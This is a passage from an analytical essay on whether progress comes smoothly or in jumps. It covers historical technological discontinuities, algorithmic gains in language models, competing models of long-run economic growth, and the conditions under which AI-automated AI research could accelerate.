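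| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest temperature for superconduction | 140 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports that 12 of the 38 trends had at least one such jump, and that these jumps accounted for 14% of all progress on average. That was more than Grace had expected, but most progress still came in other ways, even though the trends were chosen for their jumps. A quicker survey of 50 technologies, chosen with less regard for jumps, found that 12 had probably had a big one. If a third of those held up under closer study, 8% of the technologies would have had a big jump, compared with 32% of the trends in Grace's sample.

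Some famous inventions caused no large jump. Penicillin produced no discontinuity in US deaths from syphilis, partly because the previous treatment worked. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was only 10 to 25 years ahead of trend. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a result four years ahead of trend in 2008 stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the deep learning boom, was less than ten years ahead of trend.

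Jumps were also more common in narrow measures. Trends in features of individual products, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, had an average of two large discontinuities each, compared with 0.3 for trends in other measures. A jump in one feature may add little to a product's overall value. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they were a cheaper way to cause an explosion. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years.

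### Choosing what to measure

Critics of the view that progress is usually smooth object that someone can nearly always look back and find a measure that improved smoothly. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was the first to succeed commercially, but early engines were practical only for pumping water out of mines. Engineers improved them gradually for decades before one could pull a train. A historian can therefore draw a smooth curve of work done per ton of coal through the whole Industrial Revolution. If any smooth curve counts as confirmation, no event could prove the claim wrong.

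The same freedom lets people find jumps. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts found a jump of over 2,000 years by measuring a 140-character message, but the cable was no improvement for a long report. Grace notes that people can define arbitrarily many similar trends, so she gives more weight to the number of events than to the number of discontinuities.

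The size of a jump also depends on which earlier trend it is compared with. British navy warships grew along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Compared with that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early, rather than about 400.

A fair test has to fix the measure and the form of the trend before anyone knows the result. It also helps if the measure tracks something people were already paying for, as the cost of moving a ton of cargo does. AI Impacts didn't meet this standard, because its researchers usually chose measures while looking for data, often with a suspected jump in mind. Its ten cases are good evidence that jumps happen, but the study is much weaker evidence of how often they happen.

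### Thresholds

Gradual progress can cause a jump when a technology is useless below some threshold. Ships held the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend. But early planes could fly only a few hundred feet, and crossing the Atlantic required a range of about 1,600 miles. By the time planes had that range, they flew at about 120 miles an hour, four times as fast as the best liner. Their speed had grown by only about 9% a year, but the record jumped because 16 years of gains counted toward it all at once.

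The size of such a jump depends on how much better the new technology is than the old one when it crosses the threshold. Intercontinental missiles are an extreme case. A ballistic missile flies most of its path without power, so it must reach about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The first one to succeed was therefore bound to be much faster than the fastest plane.

Grace points out that people could have seen this jump coming by tracking the speed of rockets. Thresholds are therefore a weak reason to expect surprises, at least when the new technology's progress is public and people know roughly where the threshold lies. The wiki page *Lumpiness* describes a harder case, in which an AI system needs many small insights but improves very little until the last one is in place. The number of insights wouldn't smooth out that jump, and researchers might not know how many were still missing.

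### Crowded fields

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that in fields with a lot of spending and impact, most progress is gradual by most measures. When many people work in a field, somebody finds each improvement soon after it becomes possible, whereas useful ideas in a neglected field can lie unused until one team picks up several at once. A new approach also tends to start out worse than the old one, and in an important field people notice and invest in it well before it becomes better.

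The averaging formula also suggests that progress is less smooth when there are fewer projects, since the total from four equally large independent projects fluctuates by 50% and the total from 10,000 by 1%. Some of AI Impacts' cases fit this pattern. The German army built the Paris Gun mainly to frighten Parisians, and its shells reached an altitude of 25 miles when the known record was about one mile, probably because nobody had previously had much reason to shoot that high. Progress in nuclear weapons jumped for a different reason, a sudden increase in effort. The field hardly existed before physicists discovered fission, and then the Manhattan Project spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars within a few years.

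The weakness of this view is that its predictions depend on where one draws the boundary of a field. Few people were working on aeroplanes when the Wright brothers flew, but many more were working on flight, including balloons and airships. After any surprise, a defender of the view can say that the winning approach was its own uncrowded field.

One reply is that narrow fields should have more jumps than broad ones, because a broad field averages over many narrow ones. This is consistent, but it doesn't settle which average matters. Nuclear weapons might look like a modest step in an average over all military technologies, yet they had a large effect on the world. Smooth progress may also attract researchers rather than result from having many of them, since people join fields with many small, profitable improvements. If so, adding researchers to a field with a few large discoveries might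 speed it up without making its progress smoother.

Christiano's view can be tested if the boundary is set in advance, for example by counting everyone paid to work towards a given goal. If the view is right, jumps should become rarer as spending on the goal rises. Grace lists this as an open question.

### Chains of improvements

Improvements can also arrive in a burst because each makes the next possible. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, calls this a cascade. In his example, farming led to regular trade, trade led to records of debts, and these led to writing. He guesses that human brains pulled ahead of chimpanzee brains in a similar way. Natural selection would have continued at the same pace but reached a point where one easy improvement led to another.

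Superconductors are a better documented case. These materials carry electricity without resistance, but only when very cold. The record temperature had risen slowly for 75 years, and physicists thought that theory limited it to about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986, researchers found a superconductor that worked at around that temperature, in an unexpected family of ceramics. The record passed 90 degrees within a year and reached about 125 by 1988.

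Cascades weaken the averaging argument because the innovations in a chain aren't independent. Suppose each innovation leads to a random number of others, m on average. If the chains finish within the year, fluctuations in the yearly total are 1/(1 − m) times as large as they would be without chains. With 10,000 innovations a year and m = 0.9, they rise from 1% to 10% of the total. At m = 1, the number of innovations in a chain follows a fat tail with an exponent of only 0.5, so one chain can outweigh all the others combined. Strong feedback would therefore make growth less smooth as well as helping it accelerate.

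However, most chains take much longer than a year. Writing appeared thousands of years after farming, a gap that looks short only on a very long timescale. A cascade produces a jump in yearly figures only if people can complete each step quickly, as they could when mixing and testing new ceramics.

Yudkowsky distinguishes cascades from cycles. In a cycle, the same step repeats, as in a nuclear chain reaction. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, the radiation rose and levelled off each time the physicists pulled the control rod out a little further. After they pulled it out a final twelve inches, the radiation doubled every two minutes. The change was abrupt but expected, because Enrico Fermi had calculated beforehand at which layer of uranium and graphite it would become possible.

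The essay's third source of jumps is insight, a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. An insight can make many innovations arrive together, and averaging doesn't remove this kind of correlation. But people have to apply the insight to each problem in turn, which can again take decades.

### Algorithmic progress in language models

Language models are a good test because researchers can rerun old methods and measure what each innovation added. Ho and colleagues estimated from past models that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000, or about 2.8 a year. That looks like steady exponential progress from a long series of improvements.

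Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed innovations from a small model to measure how much each had contributed. Most reduced the computing power needed by less than half, and together, all those tested gave less than a tenfold gain. They also compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one word at a time. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from needing 7.9 times less computing power to reach a modest level of performance to needing 29 times less to reach a higher one.

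Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 352-fold gain to the switch to the Transformer. Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers divide computing power between larger models and more training text, adds a factor of 3.7. All the other changes they counted add a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Because these gains multiply, their shares are measured in logarithms, which gives the Transformer 72% of the progress and the two large changes together 88%. The researchers conclude that algorithmic progress comes in jumps more than smooth trends suggest.

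Within algorithms, one innovation, the Transformer, was very large relative to the total, contrary to the third premise. But it wasn't a huge jump when researchers introduced it in 2017. At that year's training budgets, its advantage was about 77-fold, which is about four years of progress at 2.8-fold a year and well short of AI Impacts' ten-year standard. It would meet that standard only if the earlier trend was slower than about 1.5-fold a year, which is possible because the 2.8 figure includes the Transformer itself.

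The rest of the gain appeared gradually as developers trained larger models. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, explains how this can be mistaken for new algorithmic progress. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, the usual method records a tenfold algorithmic improvement over those years, even if nobody changed the algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured rate of improvement also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger modern models gains 63% a year in efficiency compared with LSTMs, but nothing compared with a standard Transformer.

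These results rest on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the experiments were about five orders of magnitude smaller than the largest training runs to which the results apply. It calls the role of scale plausible, but argues that better training data was also important. One reason is that models kept improving over the past year although the computing power used to train them grew little.

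Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with every combination of yearly methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better model designs a 3.7-fold gain. The Transformer came before this period, so the modest gain from design is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' account. The data gain came from several rounds of wider collection and better filtering, which is closer to Hanson's picture of many small lumps. But the models were tiny and the benchmark easy, and Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models. Neither experiment covers reinforcement learning, which Patel and Han credit with many of the gains of the past two years.

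At the frontier, computing power has mattered more than algorithmic improvements. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Shared algorithmic progress was worth a factor of 7.5, while the computing power behind the best-performing model grew about 5,000-fold. Individual developers did find large advantages, and two models from the same firm could differ more than 40-fold in efficiency. But computing power explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier, so these differences had little effect on the overall trend. Smooth progress in AI has therefore depended heavily on steadily growing investment, much as research in general does under the fourth premise.

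If growth in computing power slowed, algorithmic progress might slow too, because some gains appear only at larger scales. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have developed algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected computing power to keep growing. With a fixed supply, they might have found better ways to use small training runs.

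## Long-run history: separate growth eras or continuous acceleration

Single innovations seldom change how fast a whole economy grows, yet the world economy's growth rate has risen enormously over human history. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings took many thousands of years. Robin Hanson divides this history into a few eras of steady exponential growth with rare, fairly short transitions between them. The economists Michael Kremer and David Roodman instead find that growth kept accelerating as the world's population and economy got bigger. Exponential growth is normal in Hanson's account, but in Kremer and Roodman's the steady growth of the last century is an exception.

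### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) models world output over two million years. For the last 12,000 years, Hanson used a series by the economist Brad De Long, who had combined population estimates with rough guesses of income per person. For earlier times, Hanson had only two population figures, about 10,000 people in 2,000,000 BCE and half a million around 750,000 BCE.

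He described the series as a combination of exponential curves, which he called growth modes. For example, foragers' output might double every 224,000 years and farmers' output every 909 years. At first, farmers produce so little that total output still grows at the foragers' pace. But the farmers' share keeps rising until total output grows at their pace. The economy's growth rate rises about 250-fold, even though each group's growth rate stays constant.

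A simple sum of two curves made the industrial transition more abrupt than it was, so Hanson combined them with a more flexible formula:

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the old and new modes. If a = 1, this is the simple sum. A higher a makes the transition sharper, and a value close to zero makes it very gradual. Hanson suggests that farming replaced foraging quickly because the two competed for land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other.

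| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Increase in output due to the mode | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 480-fold | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 190-fold | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | over 580-fold | 0.094 |

This fit had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for a single accelerating curve, which reached infinity in 2004. But Hanson's formula has eight adjustable numbers, and estimates of prehistoric populations are uncertain by much more than 2%.

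Hanson then estimated that if a further transition resembled the earlier ones, the economy would double every one to two weeks. The timing was much less certain, and different ways of comparing the eras gave dates from 1976 to 2120. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson expected a doubling time of "days, not years" but called the evidence for this weak.

The fitted curve overestimates recent growth. It puts the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2020 and predicts that output would then be growing by between 5% and 6% a year, later rising to more than 11%. Actual growth averaged less than 4% a year between 2000 and 2019. Hanson's later writing gives the industrial era a doubling time of 15 years, the same as his simpler sum of curves.

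### Meta-innovation

Hanson now attributes the transitions to meta-innovation, meaning better ways to create and spread innovations. *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* lists four cases: natural selection, human culture, farming and industry. Under natural selection, the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 30 million years. The human economy then doubled every 250,000 years with culture, every thousand years with farming, and every 15 years with industry. Between transitions, the growth rate stayed steady for seven to twenty doublings.

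Hanson thinks all four mainly improved how innovations spread. Reproduction spreads useful genes, and culture lets people copy useful behaviour. Farming made populations denser and more settled, which may have connected them through long-distance trade, travel and conquest. For industry, his best guess is the networks of European experts who shared techniques through mathematics and Latin.

He is less sure about the recent cases than the old ones, and least sure about industry. He had explained farming differently in *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, saying it began once people knew enough about plants and animals to live in one place.

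Meta-innovations are also hard to recognize in advance. Sex, language, writing and computers all look like better ways to create or spread innovations, but Hanson finds no change in the growth rate when they appeared. He suggests that they were necessary for later transitions but not sufficient. That may be true, but if people can identify a meta-innovation only by the faster growth that follows, the concept doesn't help them predict one.

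Hanson's account also has to explain why faster growth didn't start earlier. He proposed that each growth mode needs an economy of some minimum size, density or level of technology. Networks of specialists, for example, can't form where nearly everyone has to grow food. If so, size determines when a transition becomes possible, which brings Hanson closer to Kremer and Roodman, who think size affects growth all the time.

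### More people, more ideas, more people

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined two older ideas. The first, also part of Jones's model, is that a larger population makes more discoveries, which benefit everyone. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that people who could produce more food had more surviving children, until income per person fell back to near subsistence.

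Suppose that 10 million people make enough discoveries to raise productivity by 0.01% a year, and that each 1% gain in productivity lets the land support 2% more people. Population then grows by 0.02% a year. Once there are 100 million people, they make ten times as many discoveries and population grows by 0.2% a year, so the growth rate is proportional to the population.

Some evidence supports both halves of this loop. Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor compared countries in the years 1 to 1500 and found that better technology led to denser populations but had no significant effect on living standards, as Malthus would have expected. Kremer compared societies that had no contact with one another and found that those that started with more people later progressed faster. There were only a few such societies, though, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals.

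Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, used a more general equation for the growth of world output, y:

growth rate = s·y^B

The constant s sets the speed, and B measures how strongly growth responds to size. The exponent p in the toy equation equals 1 + B. Kremer's prediction is B = 1, but output reaches infinity in finite time whenever B is above zero.

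| B | Increase in the growth rate when output doubles | Time to infinity, starting from 1% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | never |
| 0.1 | 7% | 1,000 years |
| 0.55 | 46% | 182 years |
| 1 | 100% | 100 years |

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation of this kind to world population and projected that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026. But population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has fallen since.

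Roodman fitted the equation to world output since 10,000 BCE. He added random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention could affect all later growth, and estimated B at 0.55. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* found the equivalent of a B between 0.5 and 0.75. In the median case of Roodman's simulations from 2019, output became infinite in 2047. He doesn't expect this to happen, because the model ignores natural resources and the time people need to adopt new technology. He takes the result as a sign that long-run growth is unstable and could speed up greatly or collapse.

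Writing for Open Philanthropy, Roodman used simple numbers to show how such a loop accelerates. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input rises by four, from two to six. Output is then 36, so it grew fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

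Growth can accelerate in this way even while research gets harder, as long as people, skills and capital all grow with output. Roodman recalculated β for the United States with research effort measured in inflation-adjusted dollars and got about 4. Putting that into his formula gives a B of about 0.15, so each doubling of output would still raise the growth rate by about 11%.

### Where Roodman's model misses

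To test the model, Roodman predicted each data point using only earlier data. If the model were right, the actual values would be spread evenly across the percentiles of its predictions. But output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated histories. The values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, while all four values since 1990 were low. This pattern suggests that the Industrial Revolution was more than a random fluctuation around a smooth acceleration.

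The recent error is large. For output to reach infinity in 2047 with B = 0.55, it would have had to be growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. With the same B but growth of 3.5% in 2019, it would reach infinity in about 2071.

The model also works less well for the distant past. When Roodman fitted it to a series that starts in 1,000,000 BCE, the fitted model implied a 98% chance that humanity would never have taken off. He prefers the estimate that starts in 10,000 BCE, partly because language may have changed how innovations spread. But making an exception for language brings his account closer to Hanson's, which divides history into separate growth eras.

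### When richer people stopped having more children

Kremer's loop works only if people who produce more also have more surviving children. This link broke during the demographic transition, the shift from high birth and death rates to low ones. Worldwide, the average number of births per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s. Oded Galor argues that new technology made skills more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. Roodman builds this explanation into his larger model.

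Higher output has since gone mostly into higher incomes. In Jones's equation, growth then settles at a rate that depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. The argument for exponential growth assumes that research inputs grow roughly exponentially. In Kremer's account, the number of potential inventors grew faster than that for most of history, so the assumption fits only the period after the feedback between population and technology ended.

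However, US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about the same rate. Roodman therefore doubts that population growth explains the steady growth in income. In Jones's accounting, a rising share of people working in research made up for slower population growth after 1950, which partly answers this doubt.

AI Impacts considers it unclear whether growth used to accelerate because there were more people or because the economy was larger. If population was the cause, a slowdown was likely, because a population can't double much faster than every 10 to 20 years without radical changes in fertility.

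### Did world growth peak in the 1960s?

Vinding (2021) pointed out in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* that Roodman's model fits worse over time. Growth was near the top of the predicted range in nearly every period from 1600 to 1970, then near the bottom from 1980, and has generally moved lower since.

Vinding later argued that world economic growth may have peaked for good. Growth averaged more than 5% a year in the 1960s and about 3% in the 2010s, although output doubled about three times in between. In De Long's estimates, Vinding found no earlier period in which the underlying growth rate was lower after three doublings of output than before them. If the growth rate were proportional to output raised to the power B, with B = 0.55, three doublings should have roughly tripled it.

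This is strong evidence that Roodman's equation no longer describes the world economy. It is weaker evidence against Hanson's model, whose eras lasted at least seven doublings without acceleration. But that model has steady growth within each era, so a fall from 5% to 3% doesn't fit it either.

The usual reply is that population growth slowed by about one percentage point between the late 1960s and the 2010s, which directly accounts for about half of the decline in output growth. The end of rapid catch-up growth in countries such as Japan may explain some of the rest. Vinding answers that innovations per person have also declined, so slower population growth can't be the whole explanation. Still, Kremer's loop predicts slower growth once higher output stops producing more people. The slowdown is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if some other input to research began to grow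 with output.

The decline was also uneven, and most of it happened before 1980. O'Neill (2020) put world growth at 3.3% a year in the 1980s and 1990s and about 3.5% in both the 2000s and the 2010s.

Part of Vinding's wider case turned out to be wrong. Vinding wrote in 2021 that the rapid growth in computing power for the largest AI training runs seemed to have stopped after 2018, but it continued.

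Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* argues that 120 years of steady growth is too short a period to rule out another increase in the growth rate, given how much the rate has risen before. That is reasonable, since farmers in 1700 could have pointed to thousands of years of slow growth, and growth later sped up. But this doesn't show that another increase is likely, or when it would come.

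### How much the early data can show

In 2020, the researcher Ben Garfinkel challenged the evidence for continuous acceleration. He argued that most population figures from before 1500 are guesses, and that even taken at face value, they don't show the growth rate rising with population before the Industrial Revolution. When he fitted a version of Roodman's equation to population data up to 1700, the estimate of B ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for exponential growth.

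Whether population growth seems to have accelerated before 1500 can depend on the starting date. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose estimates Kremer and Roodman both use, put world population at about 5 million in 5000 BCE, 170 million in 1 CE and 425 million in 1500. By these estimates, population doubled about every 1,000 years before 1 CE and every 1,100 years afterwards, roughly as expected in Hanson's farming mode. If the comparison starts in 10,000 BCE instead, with 4 million people, the doubling time before 1 CE is about 1,800 years and growth seems to have accelerated.

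An error in one number has a similar effect. The 1 CE figures in a historical database that Roodman uses have a stated uncertainty of ±75%. If the true population in 1 CE was 85 million, the doubling time fell from about 1,200 years before then to 650 years afterwards, which would support Kremer.

When Roodman raised or lowered all the early figures together, B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. This suggests that errors in the same direction wouldn't change B much, but it doesn't test what happens if a single figure is wrong.

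The data on foragers are even weaker. Hanson's figure of half a million people around 750,000 BCE comes from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss, in which Roodman found an apparent arithmetic error. The area and population density that Weiss assumed give 9.65 million people. If that figure were right, population would have fallen by more than half before farming began. Roodman doesn't claim that the higher figure is correct, but steady exponential growth among foragers is not well established.

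Garfinkel also cited studies that use radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites as a rough guide to population. They suggest that growth surged at different times in different regions, often when intensive farming began. This fits separate transitions better than smooth acceleration. But some archaeologists doubt that the number of dated remains tracks population, and historians may have labelled farming "intensive" partly because population rose.

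Better data from after 1500 don't settle the question. Growth clearly increased before 1800, but either a transition lasting several centuries or a continuous acceleration would produce that. Crops from the Americas, such as potatoes and maize, also caused a one-time increase in the population of Europe and Asia.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether growth is proportional to output, or B = 1. Roodman's own estimate of B was only about half that. He argued that the important question is whether B is above zero, which Garfinkel's range doesn't rule out, since most of it is above zero. Roodman also wanted critics to specify how random errors enter their models, because otherwise nobody can tell which model fits better. But he praised the regional evidence and accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes.

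### What each account predicts

| | Separate eras | Continuous acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Growth between transitions | steady | rises by 46% with each doubling of output, if B = 0.55 |
| Why growth speeds up | a rare new way to create or spread innovations | a larger population or economy |
| Steady growth since 1900 | normal | a break in the loop, such as falling birth rates |
| Next acceleration | abrupt, perhaps within 150 years | gradual at first, if research inputs again grow with output |
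| Afterwards | output doubles in weeks or months | growth keeps speeding up until it meets a limit |

The forecasts differ less over the long run. If each era lasts ten doublings and each new mode grows 100 times as fast as the last, an era of 150 years would be followed by one of 18 months and then one of about five days. All later eras together would last less than two hours. A series of exponential modes can therefore also lead to a singularity, as Roodman notes.

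*A note on historical economic growth* concludes that a dramatic acceleration this century is plausible whether past growth came in separate eras or accelerated continuously. It says the case is somewhat weaker with separate eras, because there is no strong reason for the timing and speed of new eras to follow a pattern.

There have also been very few past transitions. If we count animal brains, as Hanson does, there have been about 39 doublings and three transitions since natural selection began to enlarge them. If each doubling has the same chance of bringing a transition, the best estimate is about a 54% chance of another within the next ten doublings, which would take 150 to 200 years at recent growth rates. But with only three events, the 95% range runs from about 15% to 90%. If we leave out animal brains, only the transitions to farming and industry remain, and the range widens to between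 10% and 96%.

Even these ranges are too narrow, because Hanson chose which events to count after seeing how growth changed. They also depend on a constant chance per doubling, though people now do research deliberately and on a larger scale than in any earlier era.

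## AI that does AI research: can feedback outrun diminishing returns?

In Jones's model, growth settles at a steady rate because research gets harder while the number of researchers keeps rising for reasons outside the model. AI research could break this pattern because the AI it produces can also do research. If AI systems replaced the researchers, every improvement in AI would increase research inputs, and the fourth premise, that these inputs grow roughly exponentially, would need a new justification.

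In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that once machines surpass people at designing machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. But Cunningham and colleagues show that even if AI matched human researchers at every task, progress could still slow down if research got harder faster than the AI got better.

### The condition for acceleration

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software and the stock of chips stays fixed. If doubling the software's efficiency, A, lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, research effort is proportional to A. In Jones's equation, the growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises over time if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, with the threshold at r = 1.

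People can estimate r before AI takes over the research. When research effort comes from outside and grows at a rate n, the software's growth rate settles at λn/β, which is r times n. So r is the number of times the software doubles each time research effort doubles. If effort doubles every two years and the software doubles every year, r is 2.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the threshold with an AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two such AIs. Research gets harder, so each later doubling takes more papers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If they take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Continuing this second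 pattern would fit infinitely many doublings into eight months.

The table extends this to other values of r, assuming that λ = 1 and that the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the fifth doubling | Time until software is about 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 16 months | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 3.3 months | 4.5 years |
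| 1 | 2 times | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.6 times | 12 days | 4.4 months |
| 3 | 1.3 times | 5 days | 2.7 months |

Even with r at 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in the first ten months. This depends on the starting pace of one doubling a month, much faster than the doubling about every six months that Forethought estimated for 2025. Forethought expects the pace to jump when AI takes over the research, because the chips that train a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. This would be a one-time gain in research staff that could happen whether r is above or below 1.

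### Estimates of r

Among the technologies that Bloom and colleagues studied, chips have an unusually low β of 0.2. With λ = 1, that gives an r of 5, whereas the US economy's β of more than 3 gives an r of about 0.3. Software alone could drive an explosion only if its β were closer to that of chips than to that of crops.

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated r for several kinds of software by comparing gains in efficiency with growth in research effort. For computer vision, they measured effort by the number of researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) also lists later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

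| Kind of software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, use of data | 1.6 | – |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | – |

Most central estimates are above 1, but they could be wrong in many ways. They assume that growth had already settled at its long-run rate, although research staff grew unevenly. The vision estimate is based on the compute needed to train a system, but the number of AI researchers that a set of chips can support depends on the compute needed to run one. The number of people in a field is also a poor measure of how much useful work they do.

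Forethought raised the figures by up to a factor of two for improvements made after a model's main training, and by up to another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency measures miss, which gave a best guess of 1 to 4. It then cut the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because growing computing power had helped past software progress and would not help an explosion on fixed hardware. These adjustments are judgements, and together they matter more than the difference between most of the estimates in the table.

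### Experiments need chips

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power as well as labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If the number of chips is fixed, a million new AI researchers could spend much of their time waiting for results.

In another estimate from the same paper, researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that the other two thirds pay for computing power for experiments, and that each input affects research in proportion to its share of the cost. If AI labour grows by 1% and experiments don't, research effort grows by only a third of a percent, and an r of 1.9 becomes an effective r of about 0.6. But if better software also reduces the computing power each experiment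 needs in the same proportion, both inputs grow together and r stays at 1.9. So r for language models could plausibly fall on either side of the threshold, depending on whether experiments come to need less computing power.

Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size. Forethought gives the example of algorithms that would let a researcher train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop. It also points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from training runs that used less than a thousandth of its computing power, so researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. Automated researchers could also plan experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early, and concentrate on methods that need little training.

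These replies are weaker if the most valuable ideas work only at large scale, as the Transformer's growing advantage suggests. Laboratories would then need experiments that grow along with their best models, and more efficient software wouldn't let them run more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the computing power available for training limits how much a better algorithm can help. Capabilities would then stop rising until somebody built more chips, even if AI invented much better algorithms.

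In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power to try to measure how easily one can replace the other in AI research. Their estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the findings inconclusive. Ho and Whitfill argued the same year that the debate needs experiments, in which a laboratory could randomly give some teams more staff and others more computing power, then compare their progress. This would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest first asking research managers how much faster their work would go with twice as many people, twice as many chips, or both.

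### A threshold for current models

In the ratio r, an improved AI counts as a larger number of equal researchers. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, better software instead makes AI more capable, and more capable AI contributes to research. Existing software then affects further progress through two feedback loops, because it makes new improvements easier or harder to find and also provides better AI researchers. Each loop has an elasticity, and if the two sum to more than 1, progress can accelerate even if outside inputs don't grow. In Jones's equation, the first elasticity is 1 − β. If research effort is proportional to A, the second is λ, and the condition is again that λ exceeds β.

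To apply this to real models, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year while research effort also triples, so each 1% rise in effort eventually brings a 1% gain in efficiency. Past models suggest that tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. To produce the next tripling by itself, that seven-point gain would have to triple research effort, or raise research productivity by about 15% per point.

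For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7 and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. If all of that gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%, well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the gain, so the true figure may be lower.

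The threshold is as uncertain as the 9%. Another estimate in their survey of the evidence puts the growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year. With the same growth in effort, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, which current models would already have passed. But research effort may now be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

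The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. Improving a weak model adds little to research, and Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last six of the 16 points, each of those points would have raised productivity by about 23%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think the feedback is getting stronger, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

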